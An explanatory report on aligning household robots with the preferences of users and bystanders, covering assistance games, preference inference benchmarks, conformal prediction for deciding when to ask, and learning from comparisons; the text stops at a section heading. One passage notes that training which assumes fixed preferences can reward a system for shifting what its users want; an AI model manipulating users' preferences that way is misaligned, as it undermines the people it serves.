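# Aligning robots with the preferences of the people who share their space

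## Robots that share a space with people, and what aligning them means

A robot that works among people must do its job the way they want, without hurting anyone. *Alignment* is the effort to make an AI system pursue what people want, and much of the research on it concerns chatbots, which produce text. A robot is an *embodied agent*, an AI system that senses and acts through a body, so if it misreads a request, it can break a glass or bruise a child.

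Consumers buy tens of millions of robots a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. But most robots do one job in a clearly defined space, and general-purpose household helpers are still rare, although some are now on sale. People in the field disagree about how soon that will change. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years away from being solved. In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

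### Setting the table

Suppose Ana and Ben have a household robot, and Ana tells it to "set the table". She wants it done fast because guests arrive in ten minutes. Ben wants it done carefully because the glasses were expensive. A friend's toddler is wandering in and out of the room. Ana's request is an *underspecified instruction* because several behaviours would satisfy it literally, but Ana and Ben would like some better than others. How each of them wants the job done is a *preference*. Ana and Ben are the robot's *users*. The toddler is a *bystander*, someone who is affected by the robot but gives it no instructions or feedback.

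Several technical terms recur in this report. A robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, such as laying the table. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show how to do the task. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot movements. A *simulation* is a computer model of the robot and the room, where a policy can be trained without breaking anything, though a policy that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot.

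Most of the robots that could attempt Ana's request today run on vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how builders start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output actions. *FoveaVLA* (2026) writes the resulting policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ). Given an observation oₜ (camera images and the robot's own state) and an instruction ℓ, the policy outputs a chunk Aₜ of the next H movements. The controller may carry out only the first few before the policy takes a new observation and outputs a new chunk. The policy usually learns by imitating demonstrators, and the formula has no term for Ana or Ben. If the demonstrators set tables slowly, the robot will tend to do the same no matter who is asking, unless the instruction or some further input changes its behavior.

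Many demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot remotely, often through a virtual-reality headset. According to Bıyık in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the standard practice is to collect hundreds of high-quality demonstrations for each new task, usually by teleoperation.

Researchers also use teleoperation in *Wizard-of-Oz* studies, where participants believe that the robot is acting alone while a hidden operator moves it or chooses its words. The aim is to learn how people would respond to a robot that nobody can build yet. If Ana took part and said she liked being asked before the robot touched the good glasses, her answer would be evidence of what she prefers, but not that any policy can pick the right moment to ask.

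### The assistance game

Researchers have long used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what someone wants from how they behave. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The inverse method takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, assuming the person acted optimally or close to it.

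*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. First, a robot might infer from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but if it adopted the same reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward and letting it learn what that reward is. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person behaves efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher shows where the spare supplies are and explains what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate, and a good learner asks what the button with the steam symbol does. The assumption of efficient behaviour leaves out both the teacher's explanations and the learner's questions.

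Their alternative is a two-player game between the person and the robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how those actions change the state. The reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, a parameter representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players receive the same reward at every step and try to maximize its expected total, with later rewards counting for less. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to help. At the table, θ might determine how to weigh saving a minute against the risk of chipping a glass.

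An example from the same paper shows why it helps to teach the robot. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. The robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, making only staples yields 92(1 − θ), making only paperclips yields 92θ, and making equal numbers yields 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between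 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55), whereas a person who ignored the robot's turn would do so only at θ = 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated two-dimensional grid, with an algorithm in place of the person. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show whether people teach this way.

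To solve the game exactly, the robot has to plan over everything it might come to learn about θ, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe as intractable in general. They also show that the inverse method, which takes less computation, can fail badly. In their toy task, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. At one point the shape she wants allows only one sensible next move, a block at the side, while the other shape allows that block or one on top. The robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone. If its probability for the right shape is b, seeing the side block raises it to 2b/(1 + b), because that move was certain under the right shape and had probability one half under the other. When b starts below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot finishes the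 wrong shape. It also does so if she puts her block on top, so no move of hers can correct it. Their remedy is a robot that treats each move as possibly chosen to inform it. This robot identifies the goal in one step, but only in a limited class of games.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead scaled up an approximate solution. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a world based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A neural network predicts the goal and the player's next action, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The method requires a model of how people behave, which the team built partly from 18 recorded episodes of five people playing.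 A household robot would need a comparable model of how Ana and Ben behave.

It would also have to work in a kitchen where most of the game's assumptions fail. The original game has only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to several people with different payoffs and found that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, so people may have reason to mislead the robot. Ben, for example, could exaggerate how much he minds about the glasses. The original game also assumes that θ never changes, but Ana will stop caring about speed if her guests cancel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training that assumes fixed preferences can reward a system for shifting what its users want. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment without that assumption and finds that each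 either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

The game also assumes that both players can see the whole state and each other's actions, but Ana may be upstairs while the robot's camera faces a cupboard. Both are supposed to start with the same probabilities for θ, though Ana has no idea which ones the manufacturer gave the robot. The person is also supposed to know θ exactly, but Ben may not realize he wanted the blue plates until he sees the table.

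The best possible pair of strategies requires the two players to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that doing a task well could be easier for a person than teaching it well, because an optimal teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. The toddler is not a player, so her interests count only as far as θ includes them. The assistance game does not describe the robots that people are building, but it is still useful as a standard because it makes precise what it would mean for a robot to act well while unsure of what someone wants.

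Those robots come largely from a separate line of research. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and by 2008 there were versions that allowed for human error. The assistance game followed in 2016. In 2017, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts, researchers learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of trajectory segments, an approach that developers later applied to chatbots. Robot models, meanwhile, grew out of imitation. RT-1, in 2022, learned from about 130,000 episodes on 13 robots of a single type, and RT-2, in 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's latest robot model controls entire humanoids. Kadam and Parsa report that Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models, from October and November 2026, instead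 control robot arms by writing and running code.

### What a body changes

If a chatbot misreads Ana, she can delete its reply, but a robot that misreads her may break something. When the Minecraft assistant built a wall too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. That kind of correction works only where actions can be undone. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot whose user can refuse or stop any activity at any time. This rule is sensible, but the user may stop the robot too late, after its arm has hit a glass. The paper also notes that the risk of rare catastrophes is hard to estimate from experience because so few occur. The system it proposes, which combines planning rules with a physical model of the robot, has run only in simulation.

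For a robot, delay is also an action, because people keep moving while it computes. A chatbot can take half a minute to reply without this problem. Kadam and Parsa describe models that compute a few times a second but must control a robot smoothly at tens of movements a second, which is one reason for producing movements in chunks. If a model computes three times a second, a toddler moving at one metre per second covers about 33 centimetres between computations.

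Stopping is often right, but it is not always harmless. Parada says the reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, though this is the company's own claim. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan over the edge of the table is still dangerous, and a humanoid can fall when it stops. Brooks, quoted in Scientific American, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Pausing to ask Ana a question also takes time, which was what she cared about.

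Feedback is slow to collect for the same physical reasons. A person can compare two chatbot answers in perhaps half a minute, but to compare two ways of setting a table, Ana has to watch both. If each takes four minutes, a hundred comparisons take more than thirteen hours. Bıyık, whose group develops such methods, says comparisons are easier for people than demonstrations but warns that each one carries little information, so the robot may need many more rounds. Cutting the task into smaller pieces may not help. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that more than half of their assistant's actions are usually movement, and it is unclear how anyone would judge a step to the left against a step up.

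A robot's choices affect everybody in the room. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a wet hallway floor where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop to protect whoever walks through next or comfort the woman, and neither choice is simply correct. The paper tested ten vision-language models, of the kind roboticists use for planning, on 8,707 generated household scenes, about 37% of them with two or more people in view. The models tended to favour safety, and accommodating people's routines, over privacy. The scenes were synthetic pictures and no physical robot was involved, so the results show which choices a planner tends to make but not how a robot would carry them out. The toddler has a more basic problem, because she will never rate a trajectory, and feedback from Ana and Ben will cover her only when they think of her.

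### Three kinds of failure

If dinner goes badly, it matters which fault was responsible, because the repairs have little in common.

The robot may have the wrong idea of what people want, as when it polishes each fork while Ana is in a hurry. Better information about her preferences might help, though a gentler arm would not. But information is not always enough. When Han and colleagues told their models to prioritise a value that conflicted with the models' default preference, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

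A robot can also understand what people want and still act unsafely. Suppose it carries the glasses one at a time, exactly as Ben would like, but swings its elbow into the toddler. Ana and Ben obviously want the child unhurt, so this could also count as a mistake about what people want. A practical way to decide is to ask whether a robot with a complete and correct description of their wishes would still have hit her. If the camera missed her or the arm could not brake in time, it would have, and asking Ana more questions would not have prevented the collision.

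The remaining failure happens before the robot arrives, when testing misses both faults. Suppose the robot passes a thousand simulated dinners in which every guest is an adult who stays seated. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. On LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark, one training recipe raised a model's average from 76.5% to 97.1%, and they warn that scores so close to the maximum hide brittleness. They also find that few studies measure how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot. So even after a thousand successful simulated dinners, the manufacturer has little idea what will happen at Ana's.

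## What an instruction leaves unsaid, and whether the robot should infer or ask

When Ana tells the robot to set the table, she doesn't mention which plates to use, where the forks go or what to carry first. People nearly always give instructions this way. The philosopher Paul Grice and the linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that speakers leave out whatever they expect listeners to supply. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, applies this idea to household robots. Someone who tells a robot to "prepare an apple" hasn't said whether to wash or cut it, or where to put it afterwards.

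Ben could fill these gaps because he has eaten at that table for years. A robot whose model was trained on web text and images can probably work out that plates go the right way up, because that is true in every home. But it can't learn from the web that Ana saves the blue plates for guests. She could try to write down all her habits, but she would surely miss some. Psychologists cited by Xu and colleagues have argued that people often form or discover a preference only when they have to choose.

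So the robot has to infer the missing details from what people do, or ask about them.

### Inferring a rule from examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could generalize one person's habits from a few examples, for a robot that tidied floors. The user typed in where a few things belong, for example that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The language model received these examples as lines of code and completed a comment summarizing them, such as "light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet". It then used the summary to choose where to put new items, such as navy socks.

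On 96 written scenarios, this method put 91.2% of new objects where the user wanted them. Accuracy was 78.5% when the model was given the examples but wrote no summary, and 45.6% when it used only common sense. The common-sense placements were reasonable but weren't what that user wanted. With summaries written by people, accuracy rose to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries. Older language models did worse on new objects because they tended to list the example objects again instead of finding a rule.

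Wu and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, which put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the overhead camera located, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects. The camera located 92.5% of them, the image classifier recognized 95.5% of those, and the arm completed 96.2% of its movements, which multiply to 85.0%. The room was easier to work in than a home because it had overhead cameras and the position of every container was entered in advance. Forty people from the researchers' own institutions compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method and preferred TidyBot's more than twice as often. But they judged the placements against a written list of someone else's preferences, not their own.

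Ana may not want to type out examples. Xu and colleagues tested whether models can instead pick up a preference by watching. Of the 290 preferences in their Preference-based Planning benchmark, 75 concern a single action, such as filling a glass halfway; 135 are rules about where things go or how to handle them; and 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning up after cooking. The main experiments use the last two kinds.

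The 5,000 test cases are set in 50 simulated scenes. In each case, the model receives three recordings of chores, with the preference they show left unlabeled. It must then write a plan for an underspecified instruction in a new scene. The recordings contain more than one pattern, so the model must work out which one matters for this instruction. *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also describes mixing in unrelated recordings.

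In one case, the recordings show fruit being put on a bed, and a DVD and a pen on a table. The new scene has a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3, a small language model, put all three on the bed, whereas GPT-4.1 moved only the fruit. This preference is a good test because a model couldn't guess it from common sense.

The benchmark compares three conditions. The model either plans directly from the recordings, writes down the preference before planning, or receives the correct preference from the researchers. The error is the *edit distance* between the model's plan and a reference plan, meaning the number of steps to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the recordings as video frames, had these average errors:

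| | Plans directly | Writes the preference first | Receives the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement rules | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Task order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Overall | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 |

The reference plans average about 16 steps for placement rules and 36 for task order. For placement rules, the error almost vanishes once the model has the correct preference, so the hard part is working out what the person wants. For task order, the model's plans are about 10 edits from the reference even with the correct preference, which is four fifths of the error when it has to write down the preference itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure is "largely one of acquisition rather than planning". Their figures support this for placement, but for task order, a model that knows Ana wants the kitchen cleaned before dinner still has trouble writing a long plan.

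Having Gemini write the preference down helps less than the table suggests. In another test, the researchers told Gemini to work out the preference but output only the plan. Its overall error fell from 16.62 to 10.14, compared with 8.19 when it wrote the preference down (8.43 in the main results). Most of the benefit therefore came from prompting the model to consider the preference. In a home, writing the preference down also lets Ana read and correct it.

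Gemini identified the right preference in 58% of cases with the recordings and 23% without them. GPT-5.5, which received a written log of the actions instead of video, was right in 85% of cases with the log and 50% without it. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to vision, but they did not run one model on both kinds of input, so some of it may come from the models themselves. For placement rules, GPT-5.5 was right 82% of the time without the log, and the log added only about 10 percentage points, so many of those preferences must be fairly conventional. For task order, the log raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%, which is better evidence of learning about a particular person.

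The models also chose each preference from a list of all the possible ones, and no such list exists for Ana. Gemini identified 68% of the order preferences when tested in the same room as the recordings but 52% in a different room, apparently because it had learned something about the room along with the habit.

Edit distance is an imperfect measure of whether someone got what they wanted. Suppose Ana likes her apples washed, and the reference plan is to pick up the apple, go to the sink, wash it, go to the counter, put it down and cut it. A plan that omits going to the sink and washing the apple is two edits away. A plan that includes every step but adds opening a drawer, closing it and wiping the counter is three edits away, so it scores worse even though Ana gets a washed apple. The benchmark doesn't penalize differences in the order of interchangeable objects, but it requires strict order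 in the tests of task order, so some of those 10 remaining edits may be differences that nobody would mind.

The recordings are also tidier than real life. A simulated agent performed the chores by following a script, so it never switched to the white plates just because the blue ones were in the dishwasher. And the researchers picked out the relevant recordings for the model, whereas a robot that had lived with Ana for a year would have to find three useful dinners among hundreds.

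People also show what they want when they rearrange things after the robot has finished. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from such adjustments and from spoken or typed corrections. It also checks plans against physical limits, since Ben may want all the glasses on a tray that holds only four. In simulated tidying of 5 to 10 everyday objects, the preferences it wrote down were much closer to the real ones when its prompt included material for learning them (a similarity of 0.86, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.39). But its score for applying preferences in new scenes rose only from 89.0 to 93.3. With plain boxes and cylinders, where common sense is less useful, that score rose from 66.7 to 85.5. The researchers also ran the system on a real arm but report no success counts.

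### Knowing a preference and acting on it

The Preference-based Planning benchmark did not require a robot to carry out the plans. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the movements of six vision-language-action models in simulated tasks built on LIBERO. The prompts included the preference, so the models did not have to infer it. Some preferences concerned motion, such as speeding up or keeping away from the stove, and others concerned technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. A third group described the user. For example, if the user was described as someone who likes to protect table surfaces, the mug should go on a coaster.

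The best model, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when the prompt contained no preference. With a motion preference, it completed 97.5% but scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preference. With a technique preference, it completed every task and scored 25.0%. Each successful run is marked 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for satisfying the preference, and both scores are a quarter of the completion rate, as they would be if every successful run had earned ¼. The model did the task but mostly did not follow the preference. When the preference changed which object or place to choose, it completed only 19.1% of tasks.

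Gemini's written plans were almost perfect once it knew a placement rule, so planning may be close to solved for placement. Getting an arm to act on the rule is a separate problem. A household robot might use one model to plan and another to move, and its movements might not follow Ana's wishes even when the plan does.

Training on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences greatly raised satisfaction, to 82.5% overall, but it fell to 28.4% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in an unfamiliar layout. This drop matters because manufacturers don't know the layout of each customer's home in advance.

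Li, Tang and colleagues also replaced some explicit preferences with hints. For example, "speed up" might become a remark that guests will use the items immediately, which is close to what Ana would say. A model trained only on demonstrations with preferences reached 42.6% satisfaction on these prompts. Training on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations as well raised that to 70.1%, but made the model worse at tasks with motion preferences.

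Combining two preferences was harder. A model that had learned each one separately satisfied both only 25% of the time, which is a problem for a robot that should be quick for Ana and careful for Ben. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the model completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. A human helper would have asked what to do, but the benchmark has no way to reward that.

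### Deciding when to ask

Watching people often leaves the robot with more than one explanation for what they do. If Ana used the good glasses at three dinners and her parents came to all three, the robot cannot tell whether the glasses are for dinner or for her parents. Asking would be sensible, but a robot that asked about everything would be useless.

A language model can assign a probability to each option, and the robot can ask whenever the highest is below a threshold such as 80%. But language models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers, so an answer given 80% may not be right four times in five. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from the model's record on cases where people already know the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in a system named KnowNo.

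KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It presents these to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. It compares letters rather than sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

The designers set the threshold beforehand, using *calibration cases* for which they know the right option. Each case scores 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With N cases and a tolerated error rate ε, they take the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting up from the smallest (the brackets mean rounding up). If that score is q, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

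Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the designers will tolerate errors 10% of the time. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so they take the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. Ana tells it to set the table, and the model gives 0.48 to the blue plates, 0.34 to the white plates, 0.12 to paper plates and 0.06 to bowls (leaving out the fifth option for simplicity). Only the blue and white plates reach 0.25, so the robot asks which she wants. If the probabilities had been 0.81, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03, only the blue plates would have remained, and the robot would have fetched them without asking.

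This works because, if the new case came from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked. In 18 of those positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right option. The chance of keeping it is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the scores having the same joint distribution in any order.

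This holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration cases, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Ren and colleagues found that their system chose the right plan about as often with GPT-3.5 as with the stronger PaLM 2, but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Longer tasks need an adjustment because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so its decisions can't be treated as independent draws from the same distribution. KnowNo treats the whole sequence of decisions as one case and bases its score on the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any decision.

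Ren and colleagues tried this on physical robots. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot handled requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. Against a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it would have chosen the right plan only 62% of the time. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities, needed help in 81% of cases to do as well. In another test, an arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. It completed 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, but had to ask at least once in 92% of them.

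In the kitchen, the robot finished the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes chose the right plan but failed to carry it out. The method also assumes that the robot's description of the scene is correct and that people answer its questions accurately. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the robot may never offer the right choice, and if Ana says "blue" while thinking about something else, the method can't correct her mistake.

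### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% in the example is an average over all possible sets of 19 calibration cases. The designers collect only one set, and it may be unrepresentative. With 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will keep the right option less than 80% of the time. If the designers wanted to be 99% sure that the promised rate held for their own set, they could promise only about 70%. Ren and colleagues deal with this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the promised rate holds with 99% probability for the set they collected.

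The 90% is also an average over requests, so it may not reassure Ben about the good glasses. If one request in ten involves the glasses, the robot could keep the right option in only 45% of those requests and 95% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

The errors may also happen when the robot doesn't ask, so nobody has a chance to catch them. In the kitchen test, the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases and chose a wrong plan in 13%. If all those mistakes happened when it didn't ask, it was wrong in about two fifths of the cases where it acted on its own. The published figures don't show how many of them did, but the guarantee would allow all of them to.

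A bigger problem is that Ana's home may differ from the calibration cases. The ranking argument holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. That may not be true of a dinner with a toddler if the designers collected their cases in an office kitchen. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that the guarantees "collapse" when the source changes. They propose generating plausible new environments with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, and allowing a margin for the difference between these and the real ones. They have tested this in a simulator.

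A small difference between the old and new situations can weaken the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that bounds the loss using the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two situations. If this distance is at most ρ, the guarantee falls from 1 − ε to no lower than 1 − ε − ρ. The paper is about optimization software, but the argument also applies to robots. If four in five of Ana's requests resemble the calibration cases and one in five is completely new, ρ is at most 0.2, so a 90% guarantee could fall as low as 70%. But nobody can know ρ for Ana's home without collecting requests there.

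The robot can also cause the change. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, a new control policy may alter the distribution of later scores and invalidate the old guarantee, so a software update could require new calibration even if nothing in the kitchen has moved. Researchers have kept extending the method despite these problems. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) cites work that applies it to teams of robots given instructions in ordinary language and to navigation by language models.

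The obvious remedy, which Ren and colleagues suggest for future robots, is to calibrate in the home, with the user telling the robot what she meant in each calibration case. Ana would have to answer hundreds of questions during calibration to reduce the number the robot asks later. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks.

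### The cost of asking

A question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the trouble of answering. Suppose the robot has a 19% chance of choosing the wrong plates, and Ana would need a minute to swap them. The expected loss is about 11 seconds, so the robot may as well go ahead. A 19% chance of putting a metal bowl in the microwave would justify a question. KnowNo counts both mistakes equally. A designer could set a lower error rate for dangerous tasks, but the robot would then have to recognize which tasks are dangerous.

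Answering a robot's questions takes much more effort for some people than for others. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, from causes such as stroke, spinal cord injury and the degenerative disease ALS. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The robot drove itself, but a hidden operator controlled its arm. The study aimed to find out how fast each participant wanted the robot to move, how often to announce what it was doing and how far away to stay.

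Each participant gave their preferences in three ways, in an order that varied between people. They filled in a questionnaire, chose between pairs of robot settings, and commented freely in speech or text while watching the task in stages. Afterwards, they rated the workload of each method on a standard scale that includes mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and the free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The pairwise method required 153 comparisons, but participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, all of them would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated free comments as less work than comparisons on every part of the scale.

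The results for comments and the questionnaire were much closer. Comments scored better on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before, and without that person, comments scored better on both. They describe the reduction in workload as significant, but they report no significance test, and one participant out of ten can shift an average a lot. The study gives good reason not to make people with paralysis sit through every possible comparison, but little reason to prefer comments to a short questionnaire, which was faster. Shankar and colleagues argue that someone has to write a new questionnaire whenever the robot gains a new ability, while people can comment on anything.

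Free-form comments are only useful if the robot interprets them correctly. "That scared me, it's too fast!" might mean that the robot should always move slowly, or only when it approaches the person. A language model interpreted each comment using a clinical framework from occupational therapy and the person's medical background. It wrote a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each, then turned these into a series of yes-or-no questions that a robot could follow. The system did this ten times per person, and a second language model picked the version with the fewest structural faults, such as a question with no valid answer at the end. If all ten had faults, the system referred the case to a human.

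Two experts traced all 42 preferences the model had inferred and found each one correctly represented in the final rules. Three occupational therapists rated the rules for safety and for how well they matched what participants had said. Shankar and colleagues report that the ratings were high, and that all three therapists were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 90% of them. Participants mostly found the settings appropriate and said they would be willing to use the robot. However, the therapists noted that the rules would not adapt as people got used to the robot, for example by reducing the announcements.

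Nobody has yet run these rules on a robot, so the participants approved only a description of its behaviour. They could all speak or type, which many people with severe paralysis cannot do. They also gave their preferences in advance, so the results don't show how tiring it would be to have a robot interrupt dinner with questions. The pairwise method was especially demanding because it went through every pair. A program that picks the most informative pairs needs fewer, though Shankar and colleagues believe that even this would be too demanding for the people in their study.

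## Learning what people want from comparisons and corrections

Ana may find it hard to describe how she wants the table laid, but if she watches the robot lay it twice, she can probably say which attempt she liked better. Many methods for teaching robots rely on choices like this. The adults with paralysis found a long series of comparisons tiring, so it matters how much a robot learns from each choice and whether it learns the right thing.

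### From a choice to a policy

To learn from Ana's choice, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each trajectory has a reward r, and that the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

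The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. The model therefore allows for mistakes and makes them more likely when the two trajectories are almost equally good.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training loop, which dates from 2017. The robot attempts the task many times, and people compare pairs of recordings. Training then adjusts a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour, to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. Another round of training changes the policy so that its behaviour scores higher. People then compare the new policy's attempts, and the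 cycle repeats.

Improving the policy is harder for a robot than for a chatbot. The algorithm used in 2017 needs new attempts after every small change to the policy. A simulated robot or a language model can generate these quickly, but Torne and colleagues consider the method too slow for a physical robot. Robotics researchers therefore look for methods that reuse old recordings.

Suppose the robot shows Ana two ways of laying the table, A and B. A scores 2 on speed and 0 on care, and B scores 0 on speed and 2 on care. The robot considers two equally likely hypotheses about Ana. Either she weights speed at 0.8 and care at 0.2, or the reverse. Under the first, A is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she would choose A with a probability of 0.77. Under the second, the values are swapped, and the probability is 0.23.

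When Ana chooses A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.77 by Bayes' rule. If she again chooses the fast attempt from a similar pair, it rises to 0.92. Bıyık describes this kind of update for any number of comparisons. A neural reward model usually keeps one best estimate instead of a probability for each hypothesis, but Ana's choices would move that estimate in the same direction.

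### A reason missing from the robot's model

Now suppose the toddler was asleep on the sofa, and Ana chose A both times because it kept away from the child. The robot has features for speed and care but none for distance from a sleeping child, so it still calculates a 92% probability that Ana wants speed, when she may want the glasses carried slowly. Asking again would make things worse, because after five such choices the probability would be more than 99%.

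In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the robot works out which of its hypotheses is correct without considering that all of them may be wrong. Giving the robot more features would help in some cases, but no list covers everything a person might care about. A robot that keeps revising the list to fit new data may also fit the latest observations too closely.

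In their main example, a robot is carrying a cup, and a person pushes its arm down by hand because they want cups kept close to the table. The robot's model includes the table only as an obstacle, so it cannot represent this preference.

### Learning from a push

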